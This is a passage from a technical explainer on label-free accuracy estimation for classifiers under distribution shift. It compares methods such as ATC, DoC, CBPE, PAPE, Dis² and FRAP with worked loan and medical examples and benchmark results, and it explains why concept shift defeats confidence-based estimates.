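errors, for an accuracy of 72.5%. ATC's estimate of 65% is too low because each case that moves below the threshold adds a whole error to the estimate but only half an error, on average, to the true count. When confidence rises instead, the estimate is too high for the same reason. ATC would avoid this only if the threshold separated right from wrong predictions perfectly. Kivimäki and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with calibrated scores, in which ATC underestimated accuracy more and more as the shift grew.

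On the source distribution itself, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy. With 10,000 labelled cases, the estimate is within about 3 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability, according to a bound that Garg and colleagues prove.

### What each estimate implies about calibration

The three estimates in the example imply different calibration gaps in the target.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Target gap if correct |
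|---|---|---|---|
| Average Confidence | 79 | 79% | 0 points |
| DoC-Feat | 80 − (86 − 79) | 73% | −6 points |
| ATC | 100 − 35 | 65% | −14 points |

Average Confidence is right only if the model's overconfidence has disappeared, and ATC is right only if it has more than doubled. The target scores are the same in every row, so they cannot be used to tell which gap between confidence and accuracy is the true one.

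Recalibrating on the source would make Average Confidence and DoC-Feat give the same estimate, but not necessarily 73%. Subtracting 0.06 from every score gives 73%. A mapping that lowers the low scores more than the high ones could also bring the source mean to 0.80, but it would give a lower estimate if the target contains more low scores than the source.

### A toy problem in which ATC is provably right

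Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate converges to the true target accuracy in a small artificial problem. Each case has a label, 0 or 1, and two features. The reliable feature r is spread evenly between γ and c for label 1, and between −c and −γ for label 0, so its sign always gives the label. The spurious feature z is +1 or −1. It usually matches the label in the source (+1 for label 1, −1 for label 0), but may match it more or less often in the target. The classifier is linear. It predicts label 1 when w₁r + w₂z is positive, and is more confident the further this sum is from zero.

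Let γ = 1, c = 5, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. When the label is 1 and z agrees with it, the sum is r + 2, which is at least 3, so the model is right and fairly confident. When z disagrees, the sum is r − 2, and the model is wrong if r is below 2. This happens in a quarter of the disagreeing cases, because r is spread evenly from 1 to 5. Cases with label 0 work the same way with the signs reversed.

Suppose z disagrees with the label in 20% of source cases. The source error rate is then 5%, and ATC sets its threshold so that 5% of source cases fall below it. These are the disagreeing cases in which the sum is within 0.5 of zero, which for label 1 means r is between 1.5 and 2.5. Half of them are errors. The other half are correct, and they equal in number the more confident errors above the threshold, where r is between 1 and 1.5.

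If z disagrees in 60% of target cases, the error rate triples to 15%. The share of cases below the threshold also triples, so ATC correctly estimates 85% accuracy. The same threshold still works because the shift changes how common disagreeing cases are but not the distribution of r among them. The theorem covers any classifier of this form with w₁ > 0 and any rate of disagreement in the target. Its finite-sample bound is loose. With 10,000 source cases, a 20% disagreement rate in the source and positive w₂, the bound puts the estimate within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability.

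A change in the range of r can bias the estimate. Suppose z again disagrees in 20% of cases, but r now runs only from 1 to 2.2 for label 1, with the mirror image for label 0. The model is wrong on 83% of the disagreeing cases, but only 58% of those cases fall below the threshold. True accuracy is 83.3%, while ATC estimates 88.3%. The narrower range has removed many of the low-confidence correct predictions that previously offset the high-confidence errors.

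Garg and colleagues say that shrinking the range generally leads to overestimation. In this example, however, the estimate is unbiased as long as the upper limit is at least 2.5, because all the cases below the threshold remain and their ratio to the errors stays the same.

This failure can occur without concept shift. The sign of r determines the label throughout, and every target input also occurs in the source, so the shift is a covariate shift and reweighting the source errors by input would give the right estimate. More generally, Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work when the number of errors above the threshold still matches the number of correct predictions below it, which nobody can check without target labels.

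### Why coarse scores upset ATC

ATC needs a threshold with exactly the right share of source scores below it. Such a threshold exists in the toy problem because, as Garg and colleagues note, the classifier gives each source case a different score. Many models give the same score to large groups of cases, so they may have no such threshold.

The lender's model has only two scores, 0.70 for group B and 0.95 for group A. The source error rate is 12.5%, but the share of scores below a threshold can only be 0%, 30% or 100%. The share closest to the error rate is 0%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for any mix of applicants. Average Confidence, by contrast, is correct both before and after the advertising campaign.

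Nearest-neighbour models have the same problem in a milder form. Such a model predicts the most common label among the k most similar training cases, and its confidence score is the share of those cases with that label. With five neighbours and two classes, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose 5% of source cases score 0.6, 15% score 0.8 and 80% score 1, and the error rate is 10%. The closest ATC can get to 10% is a threshold with 5% of cases below it, so its estimate is off by 5 points before any shift. The estimate also depends on how ties are counted. With a threshold of exactly 0.8, the estimated error is 5% if cases that score 0.8 count as above the threshold and 20% if they count as below.

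Votes from so few neighbours are noisy as well. If each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of carrying the more common label, all five agree about a third of the time. The model's confidence is then 100%, although its prediction has only an 80% chance of being right. In one test without shift, ATC was wrong by 22 points for a nearest-neighbour model. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is coarse scores fitted to noisy data. They add that a larger k might help, because it allows more possible scores and makes them less noisy.

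### Estimating precision, recall and F1

A model can have high accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. If 12.5% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 87.5% accurate but misses every sick patient. In their later paper on binary classification, Kivimäki and colleagues extend Average Confidence to measures other than accuracy with a method called Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE). NannyML, a company that makes open-source monitoring software, implements CBPE.

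For CBPE, the score s is the probability that a case belongs to the positive class, for instance that a patient has the disease. A prediction of "healthy" with s = 0.05 therefore has a 95% chance of being right. The method adds up the scores separately for positive and negative predictions to obtain an expected confusion matrix, a table of predictions against true classes:

- expected true positives = sum of s over positive predictions
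- expected false positives = sum of (1 − s) over positive predictions
- expected false negatives = sum of s over negative predictions
- expected true negatives = sum of (1 − s) over negative predictions

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients. It flags 100 of them, with a mean score of 0.80, and clears the other 900, with a mean score of 0.05.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to have the disease | 80 | 45 |
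| Expected to be healthy | 20 | 855 |

The estimated accuracy is (80 + 855)/1,000 = 93.5%, the same as Average Confidence would give. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80/100 = 80%. Recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 80/125 = 64%. F1 combines precision and recall as

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 160/225 = 71%,

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

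Miscalibration can affect a recall estimate far more than an accuracy estimate. If only 3% of the cleared patients had the disease, instead of the 5% that their scores imply, true accuracy would be 95.3% and true recall about 75%. The accuracy estimate would be less than 2 points too low, but the recall estimate would be 11 points too low.

CBPE can also produce a full probability distribution for each measure. If outcomes are independent, the numbers of true positives and false negatives follow separate Poisson binomial distributions. For recall, the algorithm computes i/(i + j) for every possible pair of i true positives and j false negatives, and adds the pair's probability to the total for that value. This takes about 90,000 steps in the example. Dividing the expected counts, as in the calculation above, is much faster but only approximate, because the expected value of a ratio generally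 differs from the ratio of the expected values. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, the average difference was already below 0.1 percentage points for batches of 100 cases. They recommend the shortcut for batches of about 500 or more when no confidence interval is needed.

The guarantee for CBPE requires calibration on the target and a model that always makes the same prediction for cases with the same score. Under these conditions, the mean score of the positive predictions is an unbiased and consistent estimate of precision, and a similar result holds for the negative predictions. A model that flags every case above a fixed score satisfies the second condition. The condition fails if, for example, doctors use further information to flag half of the patients with a score of 0.5. If 70% of the flagged patients and 30% of the others have the disease, the score is calibrated overall,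 but CBPE would expect too few true positives.

### Recalibrating for the target's inputs

A model calibrated on the source can be miscalibrated on the target even if p(y|x) has not changed. If the lender's model gives every applicant a score of 0.875, it is calibrated before the advertising campaign, when its true accuracy is 87.5%. After the campaign, true accuracy falls to 80%, but the scores stay the same, so CBPE still estimates 87.5%.

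Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) correct for such changes with Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), in a revised version of the 2024 paper that they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The method is for binary classifiers on tabular data and has five steps:

1. Collect nₛ labelled source cases and nₜ unlabelled target cases.
2. Train a second classifier, h, to tell target inputs from source inputs. Its output h(x) estimates the probability that an input x came from the target sample.
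3. Give each source case the weight w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) × h(x)/(1 − h(x)), which estimates pₜ(x)/pₛ(x).
4. Fit a calibration mapping from the monitored model's scores to the true labels of the source cases, using these weights.
5. Apply the mapping to the model's target scores and use the results in CBPE.

The source and target samples each have 1,000 applicants. Group A has 700 members in the source sample and 400 in the target sample, so h is 4/11 and the weight is about 0.57. Group B has 300 in the source sample and 600 in the target sample, so h is 2/3 and the weight is 2. After weighting, the 665 applicants in group A who repaid count as 380, and the 210 in group B count as 420. Together they make up 800 of a weighted total of 1,000. The mapping therefore turns the score of 0.875 into 0.80, and the estimated accuracy is 80%, the correct value.

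Reweighting the source errors directly would also give 80%, but PAPE relies less on the weights because it uses the target scores directly and needs weights only to correct for changes among cases with the same score. If the lender's model gave scores of 0.95 and 0.70 instead, PAPE would reach 80% even if h were useless and every weight equalled 1. With those weights, direct reweighting would return the old accuracy of 87.5%.

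The new mapping affects only the performance estimate, not the model's predictions, so it does not have to preserve the ranking of the scores. Białek and colleagues point out that any regression model can therefore serve as the mapping.

Their guarantee follows from an identity. If p(y|x) is the same in both distributions and w(x) is the true ratio pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), then for every score v

Pₛ(score = v) · Eₛ[w(x)(y − v) | score = v] = Pₜ(score = v) · Eₜ[y − v | score = v].

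The left side contains only source labels and weights, and the right side measures miscalibration on the target. A mapping that makes the left side zero for every score is therefore calibrated on the target. More generally, if the absolute values on the left add up to at most α, the average calibration error on the target is also at most α.

Białek and colleagues then prove that the expected PAPE estimate is within α of the true value, where α is the calibration error on the target. The proof covers measures that average values between 0 and 1 for individual cases, such as accuracy, but not F1. If α is 3 percentage points, the estimated accuracy is off by at most 3 points, apart from sampling noise. The actual error may be smaller because scores that are too high can offset others that are too low. The bound is only useful if α is known, and measuring it requires labels from the target.

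Both the weights and the mapping are estimated from finite samples. In the 2024 version, Białek and colleagues list this as a source of error, along with the chance variation in outcomes that remains even with perfect calibration. PAPE also has no guarantee under concept shift, or if some target inputs never occur in the source. If the lender began to attract applicants from a new group C, there would be no labelled cases from that group to reweight. The model would still score these applicants, and PAPE would calibrate their scores using the repayment records of groups A and B.

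## What comparisons of estimators have found

An estimator's formula shows when its estimate is right, but not how often real data meet those conditions. To see how well estimators do in practice, researchers run them on target data whose labels they hold back, then compare the estimates with the true accuracy. They usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error over many datasets or batches. No estimator has been the most accurate in every comparison. ATC was clearly more accurate than Average Confidence on the images and texts that Garg and colleagues tested in 2022, but clearly less accurate on the tabular data that Kivimäki and colleagues used in 2025.

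### Estimators that use a second model

Average Confidence, DoC-Feat, ATC and PAPE all use the scores of the model they assess. Several other estimators also use the predictions of a second model.

Generalized Disagreement Equality (GDE) trains a second model on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. It estimates the error rate as the share of target cases on which the two models disagree. Garg and colleagues point out that this doubles the compute needed for training, and that the estimate is accurate only if calibration holds on the target.

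Here, the vote of many training runs has to be calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs would label a certain kind of picture "cat" and 20% would label it "dog". Two runs agree on such a picture with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of these pictures show cats and 20% show dogs, a single run is also right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so agreement equals accuracy. If they all show dogs, two runs still agree 68% of the time, but a single run is right only 20% of the time.

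The votes can be miscalibrated even without a shift. In the loan example, any sensible model predicts "repays" for both groups, so two such models never disagree. GDE therefore estimates 100% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 87.5%.

Disagreement discrepancy (Dis²), which Rosenfeld and Garg proposed in 2023, gives a lower limit on accuracy instead of a best guess. It trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The bound is

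target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling term.

For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source cases and 17% of target cases, the target error is at most 25% plus the sampling term. The bound uses the critic's predictions in place of the unknown true labels, so it relies on the critic's disagreement with the model rising at least as much from source to target as the model's error does.

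Dis² also assumes that the same labelling rule holds in both distributions. Under pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, so every critic disagrees with the model equally often in both. Apart from the sampling term, the bound then equals the source accuracy. For the lender, the bound without that term would be 87.5%, although the true accuracy has fallen to 78.5%.

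Overlap-aware Disagreement Discrepancy (*ODD*; Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how Dis² trains its critic. Where source and target inputs overlap, Dis² trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model on similar cases, and the critic ends up disagreeing more than it needs to. ODD trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as PAPE does, and gives less weight to disagreement on target cases that look like source cases. This requires the additional assumption that, in the overlapping region, the model's errors contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

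A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data for many uses, can also provide the second opinion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use one to assess image classifiers. Their main choice is CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each class. The method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), has four steps:

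1. Rescale CLIP's class probabilities, which are nearly uniform at first, to bring them as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, with more weight on the more confident model.
3. Score each image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and adding up the products.
4. Choose a threshold for this score on labelled source data, as ATC does, and count target images below it as errors.

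Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If CLIP gives 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.75. If CLIP instead gives 0.3 and 0.7, the score drops to 0.61, so the image is more likely to fall below the threshold. FRAP assumes that the foundation model works well on the target images and does not make the same mistakes as the classifier. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method's accuracy depends on how well the foundation model generalises.

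### Image and text benchmarks

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on neural networks that classified images or texts. Some target sets contained artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, while others came from a new round of data collection or contained drawings instead of photographs. In the BREEDS benchmarks, each class covers several kinds of object, and some target sets contain only kinds that were absent from training. For example, a model might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then have to classify other breeds.

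The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, after calibration on source data. ATC here uses negative entropy as its score.

| Target data | Average Confidence | DoC-Feat | GDE | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 21.64 | 21.22 | 20.61 | 6.63 |
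| Entity-30, unseen subpopulations | 26.27 | 25.42 | 23.16 | 10.57 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Some version of ATC had the lowest error on every group of target sets in the study. Its lead was large on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but under one point on the Amazon reviews. On three of the four BREEDS sets with unseen subpopulations, even ATC's estimates were off by more than 10 points. An error of 18 points could make it hard to tell a useful model from a poor one.

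The best version of ATC varied. On corrupted ImageNet images, calibration raised the error of the negative-entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89 points and lowered that of the version that uses the highest class probability from 3.34 to 2.53. A team without target labels would not know which version to choose.

The regression version of DoC was also less accurate than ATC on Living-17. Garg and colleagues fitted the regression to labelled target sets containing familiar subpopulations, then applied it to unfamiliar ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC's error was 10.22 points without a regression. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the familiar and unfamiliar subpopulations.

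### Tabular data in small batches

These benchmarks measured accuracy on whole datasets, often with thousands of images. Kivimäki and colleagues studied what happens when a monitoring team has only a few hundred cases at a time. They created two artificial tasks, each with two input features and two classes, and trained seven common types of tabular classifier on 100,000 cases.

In the first task, the best boundary between the classes is a straight line. Cases near the line are hard because their labels are close to random, and cases far from it are easy. Hard cases made up 20% of the source and 20%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the four test sets, with p(y|x) unchanged. The researchers drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases from each test set and compared every estimate with the accuracy on that batch.

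Over all models and degrees of shift, the mean error was 1.3 percentage points for calibrated Average Confidence, 1.6 for calibrated DoC-Feat and 4.9 for calibrated ATC. The results at the largest shift, also in percentage points, differ from these averages.

| Classifier | Fall in accuracy | Average Confidence | DoC-Feat | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Logistic regression | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
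| Nearest neighbours | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 13.2 |
| Support vector machine | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| XGBoost | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

For six of the seven models, ATC's error was larger than the fall in accuracy it was supposed to measure, so assuming that accuracy had not changed would have produced a smaller error. Kivimäki and colleagues consider an estimator useful only if its mean error is smaller than the change in accuracy.

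The nearest-neighbour model, whose coarse scores interfere with ATC, accounts for only part of the difference. Without that model, the overall means are still 3.7 points for ATC and 1.2 for Average Confidence.

The order is reversed for the random forest. ATC did best there without calibration, with an error of 1.6 points at the largest shift, compared with 2.9 for calibrated Average Confidence. Two errors may have offset each other. ATC tends to underestimate accuracy when confidence falls, while the forest's scores may have become too high for the harder mix of cases.

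An error of 1.0 to 1.1 points is about the lowest we could expect here. If a model's long-run accuracy is 91.7%, an estimator that returned 91.7% would still miss the accuracy of a batch of 500 by about 1.0 points on average, just by chance. Without a shift, calibrated Average Confidence had an error of 1.0 points for all seven models.

In the second task, the classes form a circular pattern. The mean errors rose to 4.2 points for calibrated Average Confidence, 4.3 for calibrated DoC-Feat and 12.6 for calibrated ATC. Most of the rise for Average Confidence and DoC-Feat came from logistic regression and naive Bayes, which were too simple for the pattern. These two models' accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, little better than chance. For the five other models, the mean error was 1.1 points for calibrated Average Confidence and 4.2 for calibrated ATC. ATC did better without calibration for several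 of these five models.

Average Confidence can fail badly even if p(y|x) stays the same, as it did with logistic regression. After calibration on the source, the model's calibration error was 0.1 points without a shift and 27.2 points at the largest shift, where Average Confidence missed the batch accuracy by 26.8 points. The model could not distinguish easy cases from hard ones, so its confidence hardly changed when hard cases became more common. The lender's model that gives every applicant a score of 0.875 has the same defect.

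Kivimäki and colleagues found that the error of calibrated Average Confidence correlated strongly with the model's calibration error, at 0.98 in the first task and 0.99 in the second. For calibrated ATC, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.61. The result for Average Confidence is close to what the theory predicts. The most extreme points in the second task come from the two failed models.

PAPE tries to correct this kind of miscalibration by reweighting the source data. Białek and colleagues tested it on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models built from US census data, and found it more accurate overall than the other estimators they tried. These tests are much more varied than two artificial tasks, but all the data come from one source. Most of the researchers worked at the monitoring company NannyML.

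### Newer estimators and changing winners

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from the logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into class probabilities. This conversion loses information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA learns a set of reference points, or anchors, from labelled source cases. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with similar logits is correct, and ALSA averages these chances over the target cases to estimate accuracy. The method assumes that predictions with similar logits are correct about as often in the target as in the source.

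Liu and colleagues tested two versions, which differ only in how an anchor's influence declines with distance. Three of their target sets are variants of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and each has a different winner:

- On CIFAR-10.1, the Gaussian version of ALSA had an error of 1.22 points, just ahead of ATC at 1.27. The exponential version had 2.83.
- On CIFAR-10.2, the exponential version was far ahead at 0.61, while the Gaussian version had 4.19 and ATC 4.59.
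- On CIFAR-10C, which contains artificially corrupted images, ATC won with 2.28, and the two versions of ALSA had 4.18 and 5.09.

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both natural shifts, so knowing the general type of shift would not have told a team which version to use.

The comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues is broader. Its results table has 11 estimator columns and covers 18 groups of target data, all images. FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, 6.53 points, followed by COTT with 6.72. COTT is the thresholded form of Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), which measures how far the model's class probabilities on the target are from a reference distribution of classes. The two main forms of ATC averaged about 8.5 points, Average Confidence 12.3 and GDE 14.9.

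Six estimators won at least one of the 18 groups. FRAP with CLIP and COTT won six each, and COT won three. DoC and ATC won one each, as did FRAP with a second foundation model, SigLIP. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FRAP with CLIP was wrong by 12.4 points, while DoC was wrong by 2.0.

It is also unclear how much of FRAP's advantage comes from the foundation model. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.32. The scoring and the threshold seem to account for a good part of FRAP's performance.

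Studies that use the same source data do not always agree either. Each cell in the next table gives the error of Average Confidence and then the error of ATC, in percentage points. The ATC figures are for the version that uses the highest class probability.

| Source data | Garg and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
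| CIFAR-10 | 6.9 / 3.0 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 11.5 / 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 / 1.6 | 3.7 / 5.9 | – |
| MNIST | 14.8 / 2.4 | 13.3 / 13.6 | 2.0 / 10.3 |

ATC does better than Average Confidence on ImageNet in all three studies. On the other datasets, Average Confidence is ahead in at least one study, and on MNIST, ATC ranges from 12 points ahead to 8 points behind. The studies used different target sets and models. For MNIST, Garg and colleagues used a fully connected network, while Li, Zhao and colleagues used a small convolutional one. Li, Zhao and colleagues also assessed models saved at different stages of training, whose scores may relate to accuracy differently from those of a finished model.

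### Why the rankings change

The type of data and model affects how confidence relates to correctness. Liu and colleagues also tested networks that classify research papers using the links between them, with later papers as the target data. ATC had an average error of 25.3 points, compared with 9.1 for Average Confidence and 1.3 for ALSA. Average Confidence's error varied with the type of network, from 1.3 to 3.2 points for three of the four networks to 30.1 for the fourth. So a ranking of estimators on photographs is weak evidence of how they would rank on graphs or loan applications.

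Calibration can change how estimators rank on the same data. On satellite images, Garg and colleagues found that calibration reduced the error of Average Confidence from 33.5 points to 12.8, while ATC's error changed by less than half a point. A comparison without calibration will therefore make ATC look better relative to Average Confidence. Guillory and colleagues earlier found that calibration made Average Confidence worse. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that such contradictions arise because neither study reported how well calibrated its models were, and they ask future studies to report this.

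Small batches hide differences that are clear on large datasets. If a model is right on 70% of images, its accuracy on a random batch of 500 differs from 70% by about 1.6 points on average. ATC's 0.80-point error on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how well it would track accuracy on such batches. Small batches are an even bigger problem for methods that give guarantees. With 10,000 source cases and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the sampling term of Dis² and ODD rises from 3.4 points with 10,000 target cases to 7.4 points with 500.

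An interval can show this uncertainty if its width is right. Kivimäki and colleagues tested the Poisson binomial interval on simulated batches of 100 to 500 predictions, with scores that were calibrated by construction. The 95% intervals contained the batch accuracy about 95% of the time. The intervals that NannyML's software used at the time were much too wide because they did not depend on the scores in each batch.

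Which estimator does best also depends on how a study measures success. Mishra and Liu report the mean error and the coverage, which they define as the share of tests in which the estimate did not exceed the true accuracy. The results below, in percent or percentage points, exclude models trained to make source and target look alike.

| Method | Mean error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average Confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
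| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| ODD, using logits | 11.9 | 93% |
| Dis², using logits | 15.3 | 99% |

ATC is the best choice for someone who wants a close estimate, but it overestimated accuracy in 71% of the tests. A hospital that needs a safe lower limit on accuracy would prefer Dis² or ODD. ATC underestimated accuracy in simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, so a team cannot fix its errors by adding a fixed correction.

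For models trained to represent source and target inputs alike, ODD had the lowest mean error, 7.4 points, but its coverage fell to 73%. Such training can make the two distributions seem to overlap more than they do. ODD then treats the model as reliable on target cases where the model has lost important information.

Some studies measure only how well an estimator's output correlates with accuracy. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 label-free measures this way. The most reliable measures combined confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes. A model that confidently assigns nearly every target image to two or three classes out of a hundred is probably inaccurate. The best measure overall was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which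 is highest when predictions are both confident and evenly spread. ATC and DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet images, but less well for some models on a set of bird photographs and a set of images with three-dimensional changes.

Dispersity measures work best when the true classes are fairly balanced, and Deng and colleagues warn that severe imbalance can cause problems. Most of the lender's applicants repay, so a good model should predict repayment more often than default.

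An estimator's output can correlate closely with true accuracy and still be a poor estimate of it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on research papers, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy but were wrong by 25.3 points on average. They could be used to tell which year's papers were harder for the model, but not whether its accuracy was acceptable. Converting such estimates into accuracy figures requires labelled target sets where the estimates have a similar relation to true accuracy.

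Accuracy may be the wrong quantity to estimate, especially if one class is rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) study this problem, mainly for medical images, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates the scores separately for each predicted class and can average the results of three estimators. They evaluated it on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. In one task, models trained on skin images from one collection classified images from seven others. In another, models that outline brain lesions were trained on scans from one scanner and applied to scans from 12 others.

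For the classification tasks, the averaged version of MOVAL reduced the mean error of the accuracy estimate from 4.86 points, for the best existing method, to 3.09. The other measures were much harder to estimate:

| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL, averaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Recall | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |

A clinic deciding how many patients to send for a biopsy can do little with a precision estimate that is off by 24 points. MOVAL did better when the task was outlining organs and lesions, cutting the error of the F1 estimate from 7.05 to 3.44 points for two-dimensional images and from 16.13 to 7.74 for three-dimensional ones. It did not improve the recall estimate for two-dimensional images, where the errors were 3.07 and 3.09 points.

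The averaged version was best in 7 of 11 combinations of task type and measure. However, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues selected its three components separately for different tasks and measures, so the results show what a well-chosen combination can achieve but not how one fixed estimator would perform on a new task. The researchers recommend MOVAL mainly for changes in scanners, imaging protocols or sites, provided that the labels keep their meaning. If the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed substantially, they advise checking a small labelled sample.

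Finally, an overall ranking depends on which shifts the benchmark contains and how many datasets represent each. Four of the 18 groups in the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues come from CIFAR-10 or its 100-class version, where FRAP with CLIP does very well. Without these four, its average error is 6.9 points and COTT's is 5.2, so the top two swap places. Each average is equally correct for the collection of shifts it covers, but a hospital or bank may face a different collection.

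Most of these comparisons come from researchers who proposed one of the competing methods, which makes the choice of benchmark matter more. Garg and colleagues found ATC best, Białek and colleagues found PAPE best, and Li, Zhao and colleagues found FRAP best. Their measurements can still be correct, but researchers naturally develop a method with certain data in mind. A monitoring team can learn more by running the estimators on its own past batches, whose labels have since arrived, and checking which one best tracks its model's accuracy.

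### Why a stable winner would not refute the theorem

The changing rankings are a separate finding from the impossibility theorem. The covariate-shift experiments of Kivimäki and colleagues show that rankings can change even when accuracy is identifiable, because estimators also differ in how they handle miscalibration, coarse scores and small samples.

An estimator with an error below one percentage point on every benchmark would not refute the theorem either. Swapping all the labels in a two-class target dataset, while keeping the inputs the same, would leave its estimate unchanged, but a model that had been right on 90% of the cases would now be right on only 10%. The estimator's low error would show only that the benchmarks contained no such change.

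## How concept shift breaks confidence-based estimators

A classifier computes its confidence scores from the inputs alone. If the chance of each label changes while the inputs stay the same, the scores do not change, and neither does any accuracy estimate based on them. For a model calibrated on the source, the error in the estimate then equals the change in accuracy.

### The bias of Average Confidence

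Let s(x) be the model's confidence score for input x, and let c(x) be the probability that its prediction for x is correct. The model is fixed, so s(x) is the same in source and target. But c(x) depends on p(y|x), so it can have one value in the source, cₛ(x), and another in the target, cₜ(x). The expected value of Average Confidence is the mean of s(x) over the target inputs, and the true accuracy is the mean of cₜ(x) over the same inputs. The difference is the bias:

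bias = E over x from pₜ(x) of [s(x) − cₜ(x)].

This is the calibration gap on the target with its sign reversed, so a positive bias means that the estimate is too high. Adding and subtracting cₛ(x) splits the bias into two parts:

bias = E over x from pₜ(x) of [s(x) − cₛ(x)] + E over x from pₜ(x) of [cₛ(x) − cₜ(x)].

The first part comes from scores that do not match the relation between inputs and labels in the source. It can appear under covariate shift, as in the lender's model, which gives every applicant a score of 0.875. PAPE's reweighting is meant to remove it. The second part is zero unless p(y|x) changes. Source labels and target inputs contain no information about it without a further assumption.

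Under pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the first part of the estimator's bias equals its bias on the source. The second part equals the source accuracy minus the target accuracy. If the model was calibrated on the source, the first part is zero and the bias equals the fall in accuracy.

In the loan example, group B's repayment rate falls to 40% but the model's scores do not change, so Average Confidence still estimates accuracy at 87.5%, 9 points above the true value of 78.5%.

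The confidence interval is also wrong. For 200 applicants it runs from about 83% to 92%, but after the shift it contains the true accuracy for fewer than 10 in 100 batches, instead of 95. A larger batch makes the lender more certain of the wrong figure, because the interval narrows to about 86% to 89% with 2,000 applicants.

### Other estimators and recalibration

Under pure concept shift, mean confidence does not fall, so DoC-Feat subtracts nothing and returns the source accuracy. The share of scores below ATC's threshold does not change either, so ATC also returns the source accuracy.

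The overconfident classifier in the earlier example has a source accuracy of 80% and a mean score of 0.86. Suppose pure concept shift lowers its accuracy to 65%. Average Confidence still gives 86%, and DoC-Feat and ATC still give 80%. After recalibration on the source, all three give 80%. All three depend on the same unchanged scores, so their agreement is not evidence that accuracy is still 80%.

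Recalibration cannot help because it uses source labels. For the lender, 70% of source predictions with a score of 0.70 are correct, so recalibration does not change that score. PAPE's weights would not help either, because they all equal 1 under pure concept shift. The correct score for group B's predictions, 0.40, can come only from new labels or outside knowledge.

Recalibration can even increase the estimation error. If the model had been underconfident and given group B a score of 0.60, Average Confidence would have returned 84.5%, which is 6 points too high after the concept shift. Recalibrating the score to 0.70 on source data would have raised the error to 9 points.

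In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) define calibration relative to a particular sample and note that a classifier generally cannot be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift. In the loan example, label shift lowers group B's repayment rate from 70% to 50%, so no single score for the group can match both rates.

### When the inputs change as well

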